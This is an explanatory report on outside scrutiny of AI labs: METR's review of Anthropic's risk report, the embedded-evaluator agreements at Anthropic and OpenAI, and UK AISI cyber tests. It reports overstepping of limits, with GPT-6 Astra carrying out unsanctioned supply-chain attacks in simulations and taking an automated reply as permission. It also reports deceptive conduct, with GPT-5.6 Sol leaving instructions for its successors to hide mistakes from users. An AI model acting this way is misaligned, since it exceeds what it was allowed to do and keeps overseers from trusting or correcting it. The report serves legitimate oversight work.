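For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR obtained the survey questions, a summary of Anthropic's follow-up to the answers, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI progress. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous result could not have supported the words "very low".

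The survey's wording may also have pushed employees towards low answers. They were told that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model required a higher safety level, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its earlier trials with software developers, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

Of the 16 employees, three initially thought it likely that the model could become such a substitute, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had in effect counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

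One answer out of 16 does not change much, but the mistake shows how easily a reviewer can repeat a company's error when the company holds the records. METR's March review also said that all five had changed their answers. METR learned otherwise only in later correspondence, while working on the second review.

METR objected to the reasoning as well. It argued that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, by taking over all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of the research. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons.

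METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and months of public use had turned up no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate such research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion, but that alone would give the wrong idea of the review.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey and to call the improvements to the model's tools "modest". It wrote an updated review on that assumption, but METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. Both reviews include the larger objections. By the time the reviews came out in May, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's argument did not cover.

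### Narrower reviews: OpenAI's method and biological risk

METR had a more limited role in the 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, either on drawing out dangerous abilities or on additional tests. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said that it had adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented and one more as partially addressed.

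One of METR's urgent recommendations was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three other biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it could have been especially important in deciding whether the model reached OpenAI's "High" level. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version before releasing the new model.

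OpenAI partially addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It replied that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR could therefore help OpenAI run a better experiment but could not say which results should have stopped the release. OpenAI also had METR delete a reference to differences between a draft of its paper and the published version.

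METR's reviews of Anthropic leave out chemical and biological weapons, on which METR says it lacks expertise. Anthropic's February report covers them in separate chapters. The nonprofit SecureBio has reviewed Anthropic's case on this subject. SecureBio describes a kind of review in which an outside specialist sees all the non-public data behind the company's decision, asks follow-up questions, and publishes a conclusion about the risk. This resembles METR's reviews of Anthropic more than its work on gpt-oss, because the outsider judges the conclusion as well as the method.

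That access matters because outside reviewers cannot always settle questions from published evidence alone. Another group of researchers examined only the published evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. They agreed with Anthropic that this was probably right, but noticed that much of the evidence came from a few specialists, and that only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They estimated that the human participants in one automated test had received two to ten times the model's resources. They suspected that the test understated the model's ability but could not be sure without more information. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the non-public evidence for its conclusion.

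### When the outsider writes the risk report

In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead built its own argument about risk. The participants were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR had access to the companies' models and non-public information, and prepared a private report for each one.

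METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge what the companies' internal agents could do. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR also collected incidents from public documents, its own tests and private company reports to judge whether agents might attempt something harmful. The companies described how they used, trained and monitored their agents, and a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

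METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The advantage of this approach over reviewing a company's own report is that METR could choose the questions and combine evidence from several companies. METR also looked at models the companies were using internally, whether or not they were for sale. It thinks assessing each company periodically is more promising than assessing each model for release. However, much of the evidence still came from the companies, and METR could not count incidents the companies had failed to notice or decided not to mention.

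### Candour, pressure and the choice of questions

When the pilot review came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said that a detailed risk report combined with this kind of outside review could probably give a reasonably accurate picture, provided that companies and their employees do not brazenly lie. He was less sure how well it would work once the risks, and therefore the pressures, were greater. He saw the selection of a bad or biased reviewer as a particularly large threat, and the company still decides whom to invite. METR admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

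The record so far supports Greenblatt's condition about lying. METR found weak reasoning by reading closely, and could have criticised much of it from the public text alone. But it learned about the factual errors, which involved the training pressure, the flawed side-task experiments and the missing survey answer, because Anthropic investigated its questions and answered truthfully. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and a single employee interview might not have exposed the lie.

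For a November 2026 assessment on a more sensitive subject, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the gain. This makes METR's objection in May look well founded, since progress had sped up a great deal without full automation.

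Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion shortly before a planned stock market listing and two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. But it removed much of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

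His second reason is serious, because the details could increase the risk that METR was studying. By METR's own criteria, the justification is plausible but the missing material is central. Readers of the pilot could follow most of the argument and had to trust METR about a few details, whereas in November they had to trust METR about the main evidence.

The company also influences which claims are reviewed at all. As thezvi points out, Anthropic says in its policy only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not used it.

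METR reviewed two sections of that report, on misalignment and automated research, according to its *Updates*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had left its filters off for the contractor chats for 11 months. The public learned of this because Anthropic included it in its own report.

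## Evaluators working inside the companies: the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements of 2026

When METR reviews a risk report from outside, it depends on the company's staff to answer its questions truthfully and send the right records. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems, so they can look up some of the answers themselves. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Boston 25 News, 2026). Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would have them too and promised "employee-like access" to internal systems (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be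 enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

Employees of an AI company have different levels of access, so "employee-like" access could be broad or narrow. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), interpreted the pledges as covering training, evaluation and deployment. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

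Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. Testing a model also reveals little about how the company oversees it, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to an alert. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

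CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, like the compute estimate that Anthropic redacted from its pilot report.

### The terms compared

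Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes at length the statements that contain Apollo's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. The table compares three of the agreements.

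| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Size not reported; OpenAI approves each member |
| Length | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
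| Open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
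| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the contacts | OpenAI selects the contacts |
| Internal messages | Not reported | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with a special rule for what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
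| Disputes | METR can challenge redactions in public | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
| Payment | None | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

Evaluators who hope to be hired by the company they assess have a reason to be lenient. A cooling-off rule would prevent them from taking a job there soon after the assessment. Transluce's published terms contain no such rule, although OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest.

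### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Of the agreements so far, this one comes closest to the September pledges. METR had to ask Anthropic for records in its earlier reviews, but the embedded team should be able to open many of the same files as the company's risk assessment staff.

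The exclusions are understandable, but they limit what an evaluator can learn. Customer data would help an evaluator see how people misuse a model in practice and how well the safeguards work. Legal privilege could keep an internal investigation from the evaluator if the company's lawyers ran it. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring would become harder, and METR might need Anthropic's permission to learn about the design.

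Accounts of the agreement differ on whether these exclusions limit what METR can see or only what it can publish. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as examples of what Anthropic can have METR remove from a report. CNA and Clubic say METR cannot see this material, and describe the redactions only as narrowly defined. Both accounts could be true, but a limit on access is worse for readers than a redaction, because METR can still take a redacted fact into account when it reaches its conclusion. METR can also object publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far, without revealing what it removed.

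Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning before publication.

### Who can publish without permission

Clubic's headline announces that Anthropic will not be able to silence its six evaluators. That is accurate for METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but Anthropic has not given every outside evaluator the same freedom. It is developing three tiers of access:

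- narrow investigations, where the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish
- access to more information, with a right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public
- employee-like access, with similar publication rights

Only METR has employee-like access so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can veto what SecureBio publishes. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, where Anthropic disclosed that it had left its filters off for contractor chats. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. It would be more reassuring if SecureBio had those rights before it reached its conclusions.

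Anthropic has set four requirements for its evaluators, according to Clubic. They must have expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model fakes good behaviour. They must be independent, which means they own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. They must have access that extends to training and safeguards. They must also be free to publish, though SecureBio does not yet have that freedom.

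Independence is harder for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Unless Accenture keeps Faculty's evaluators well apart from that work, it is hard to see how they could meet the standard. Anthropic says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage.

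### Apollo's four claims

OpenAI published a document on outside assessments in September, shortly after Altman's pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It also wanted them to test safeguards against jailbreaks and against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The November agreements are narrower. OpenAI says they focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so misuse by customers is mostly left for later.

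Apollo's subject is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

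One report will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and detectability. This follows Apollo's own proposal in September that embedded evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A list of claims makes clear what the assessor has to establish, and makes it harder for a company to present a good general impression as proof of safety. But an assessor who sticks to the list may overlook a danger that is not on it.

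The claims also depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs a monitor could detect, clean test results and clean internal logs are much weaker evidence. Apollo should therefore demand especially strong evidence for the fourth claim. The first claim also needs careful checking. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

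In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and records of interventions in training. Apollo will also get access to monitoring systems and the behaviours they have flagged, and tools and computing power for its own tests. But Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".

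Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI attests to it as a company or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

### Transluce, METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI uses these tests to judge its own models, so if the tests are weak, many of its other claims become less reliable. Transluce can run some of its own tests and tools on the models available to it, and can ask for more access during the pilot. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good arrangement because readers of most outside evaluations never learn what the evaluator asked for and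 did not get.

The agreement has a large gap, however, because Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so Transluce would have to leave a similar discovery out of its public report. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. The committee could press OpenAI to act on the findings, but the terms that Transluce lists do not oblige the company to do so. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

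In its main assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and read records of training, evaluations and misalignment monitoring. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. This gives it more freedom than checking a fixed list of claims would, although the assessment covers only one run.

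METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of the company's monitoring. METR reports that outside testers found weaknesses in internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which is a good reason to do another assessment.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. They will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is mostly supplementation, in which an outsider contributes expertise to the developer. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not give the public an independent assessment of their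 safety.

Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI could again want to buy its assessor, which is one more reason to treat Goodfire as a partner rather than an auditor.

### An employee reports a failure

An example shows why these terms matter. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that monitoring of a large training run stopped working for two days, and that the company has never disclosed this.

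At Anthropic, the engineer can tell METR about the failure as they would tell a colleague. The METR team can then look for the gap in the company records it can access. METR can include the failure in its published assessment, because Anthropic has no veto over findings about incidents. Anthropic may require METR to remove some details, perhaps including the size of the training run if that falls in an agreed category, but readers should still learn that the monitoring failed. METR can also say publicly that it disagrees with the redaction.

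If Anthropic's lawyers had directed the investigation into the failure, legal privilege might prevent METR from reading the findings. METR would then have to reconstruct the events from other records and from what the engineer remembers.

At OpenAI, Apollo can discuss the failure with the engineer if OpenAI has approved the engineer as a contact. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Someone with embarrassing information might well keep quiet if the company has to be told about the conversation first.

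If the conversation does take place, Apollo still needs evidence it can publish. It may find the two-day gap in the monitoring records OpenAI has given it, and then it needs no attestation. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI attests that the failure happened, Apollo can report it publicly, subject to redactions. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused an attestation and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer told it.

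This rule is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But Apollo has to get its second source from the company under assessment or from records that the company lets it see. An attestation is not proof either, as METR's pilot review of Anthropic showed that a company can unintentionally give a wrong answer about its own training.

If the training run produced a model that OpenAI uses only internally, Transluce could not publish results on it, even with conclusive evidence, but it could describe the failure in the unredacted report for the board committee. SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything about a failure it discovered during its review. The same failure could therefore become public, reach only the board or stay within the company, depending on which evaluator found it.

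### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

When OpenAI announced the four agreements, Korbak argued publicly that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He said Altman's September promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

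The dismissals do not show that OpenAI fired the three for their views on evaluators, and people may judge a company harshly after it fires them. But Korbak's main point about access does not depend on his account of events inside OpenAI. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's commitment, though he is glad OpenAI chose credible partners and hopes the pilots will lead to something stronger.

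OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary document that executives of six companies signed in September. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord. If so, OpenAI can keep its formal promise without keeping the more demanding one Altman made on his own.

### Objections and replies

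Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what the assessors have missed. She also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

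Access to Slack would be particularly useful for checking a company's conduct. A formal incident report gives the company's final account, while messages from the time could show what staff knew and when, an important question after the Hugging Face attack. Internal messages also contain much personal and commercial information, so a company has fair reasons not to share them all. It could instead let evaluators search only the messages about a particular incident or training run.

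OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving assessors official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These replies answer only part of the objection, because OpenAI still decides whether an assessor may meet another employee and whether to confirm what that employee says.

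Mother Jones also criticises OpenAI for giving each evaluator different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. OpenAI says it bases access on what each evaluation needs, which is reasonable when one team studies training data and another studies a model's internals. The subject of an evaluation seems a weaker reason for differences in the right to publish. A common minimum right to publish would make the results easier to compare and prevent a company from offering the weakest rights to the evaluator most likely to find a problem.

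Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

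METR's recent work suggests that Krell is right about the limits. Its 11-week study of Anthropic's pace focused on only a few main questions, according to Boston 25 News. A team of six might examine several such subjects in a year, but not everything that matters at a company the size of Anthropic. The evaluators can use AI systems to read more, but the Hugging Face investigators could not check everything such systems produced. An embedded team should therefore say which areas it did not examine, so that readers do not assume it approved of them.

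Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics go further and say only government regulation would be adequate, because private auditors have conflicts of interest like those in accounting. METR reduces one such conflict by relying on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update, so it does not need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission to enter.

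### What METR asked for in October

METR published proposals for this kind of access on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish in good time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it thought evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

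That definition is more precise than Altman's phrase because it specifies which employee's access should be the benchmark. An evaluator studying deception should be able to do what a company researcher studying deception can do. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment teams comes fairly close to this standard, apart from the exclusions. OpenAI's agreements are further from it, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment of its models would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

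The gap seems widest on the proposal for private interviews. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee, which defeats much of the purpose of a private interview. Transluce's promise to report every request and its outcome, however, is close to what METR wanted on openness about access.

Timely publication may cause more trouble in practice. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September document gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a safety claim was false, because the public may be relying on that claim while the company works on a fix. A fixed deadline would serve both security and the public better than an open-ended delay.

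### First findings

As of 5 November, METR had listed no report as the work of its embedded team at Anthropic. METR published a study that day of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said it was separate from the embedded work. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public report could hardly have established that, which suggests what deeper access can achieve.

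The embedded team has the right to challenge redactions in public, but its reports, like that study, may have to leave out important evidence about how Anthropic trains its models. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets.

Results from OpenAI's assessors will take longer. Transluce's six weeks of access began in early December and run into January 2027. When Apollo described its project in November, it gave no starting date for its four months of access. Even if it started immediately, its work would run into March.

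## Central testing by government institutes: the UK AI Security Institute

Embedded evaluators can learn a lot about one company, but that company chooses them. A government institute has public funding and can run the same tests on models from several companies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, so it cannot block a model's release.

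If companies, governments and the public all come to rely on such an institute, it becomes a central evaluation pipeline, an arrangement in which one or a few bodies run the tests whose results everyone else relies on.

### How UK AISI obtains and tests models

UK AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees, and it describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk abilities. It doesn't need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In July it reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

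The institute's tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, persuasion, safeguards, and whether a model would sabotage safety research. It has also run test attacks on the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents.

UK AISI switches safeguards on or off depending on what it wants to measure. Developers usually run classifiers alongside a model to block dangerous activity. When UK AISI measures what a model can do, it disables the developer's cyber classifiers, which it says it can do as a "trusted testing partner". It tests the safeguards separately, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it did so for GPT-5.5.

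The institute publishes success rates, the limits of its tests and some full technical papers. It also gives away software, including Inspect, a testing framework that other evaluators can use. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other.

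### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. A company can gain from making its product sound powerful, so its claims of danger need checking as well as its claims of safety.

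UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag, the model has to retrieve a hidden string, as in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also used two cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that GPT-5.5 later completed. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

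UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, and later reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.5. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, partly because the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Small differences between such scores may be due to chance, since three successes in ten are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Digital Watch gives UK AISI's result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as two in ten, while OpenAI's system card gives one in ten. Neither figure shows that GPT-5.5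 was worse than Mythos Preview.

### GPT-6 Astra: does it stay within its instructions?

After several incidents in which models attacked real systems during tests, including its own in July, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it ran the tests before the model's public release, with the cyber classifiers off. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The institute told Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and counted how often it attacked simulated software projects outside the task.

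In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, but it was run on a smaller set of tests. When UK AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, Astra's attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

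OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days earlier, summarizes UK AISI's findings with different numbers. It reports attacks in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. The two accounts may cover different scenarios or stages of testing, but someone who had read only OpenAI's card would have put the rate at less than half the figure UK AISI published.

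Astra often asked for permission first, which the two earlier models never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that its surroundings are simulated, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. In a separate test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, though it warned that its tests covered only a small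 range of bad behaviour.

### GPT-6 Astra: how well can it hack?

On 1 December UK AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had designed the range, Zero Energy, with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route planted for the attacker, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers did not know about.

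The work took five months, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account of the test. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had automatic defences but no security team. To win, a model must obtain an administrator's credential. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and disconnected the range from the internet.

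GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same calculation used for clean test records, 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

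A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. The test therefore shows what they can do once inside a network, not whether they can get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

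### What happened to the companies' claims

| Company's claim | UK AISI's evidence | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a major advance in hacking | First model to complete The Last Ones | Confirmed, for weakly defended networks |
| GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Supported, but by one simulated network and from a start inside it |
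| Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | More out-of-scope attacks than Sol in simulated hacking tests | Qualified |
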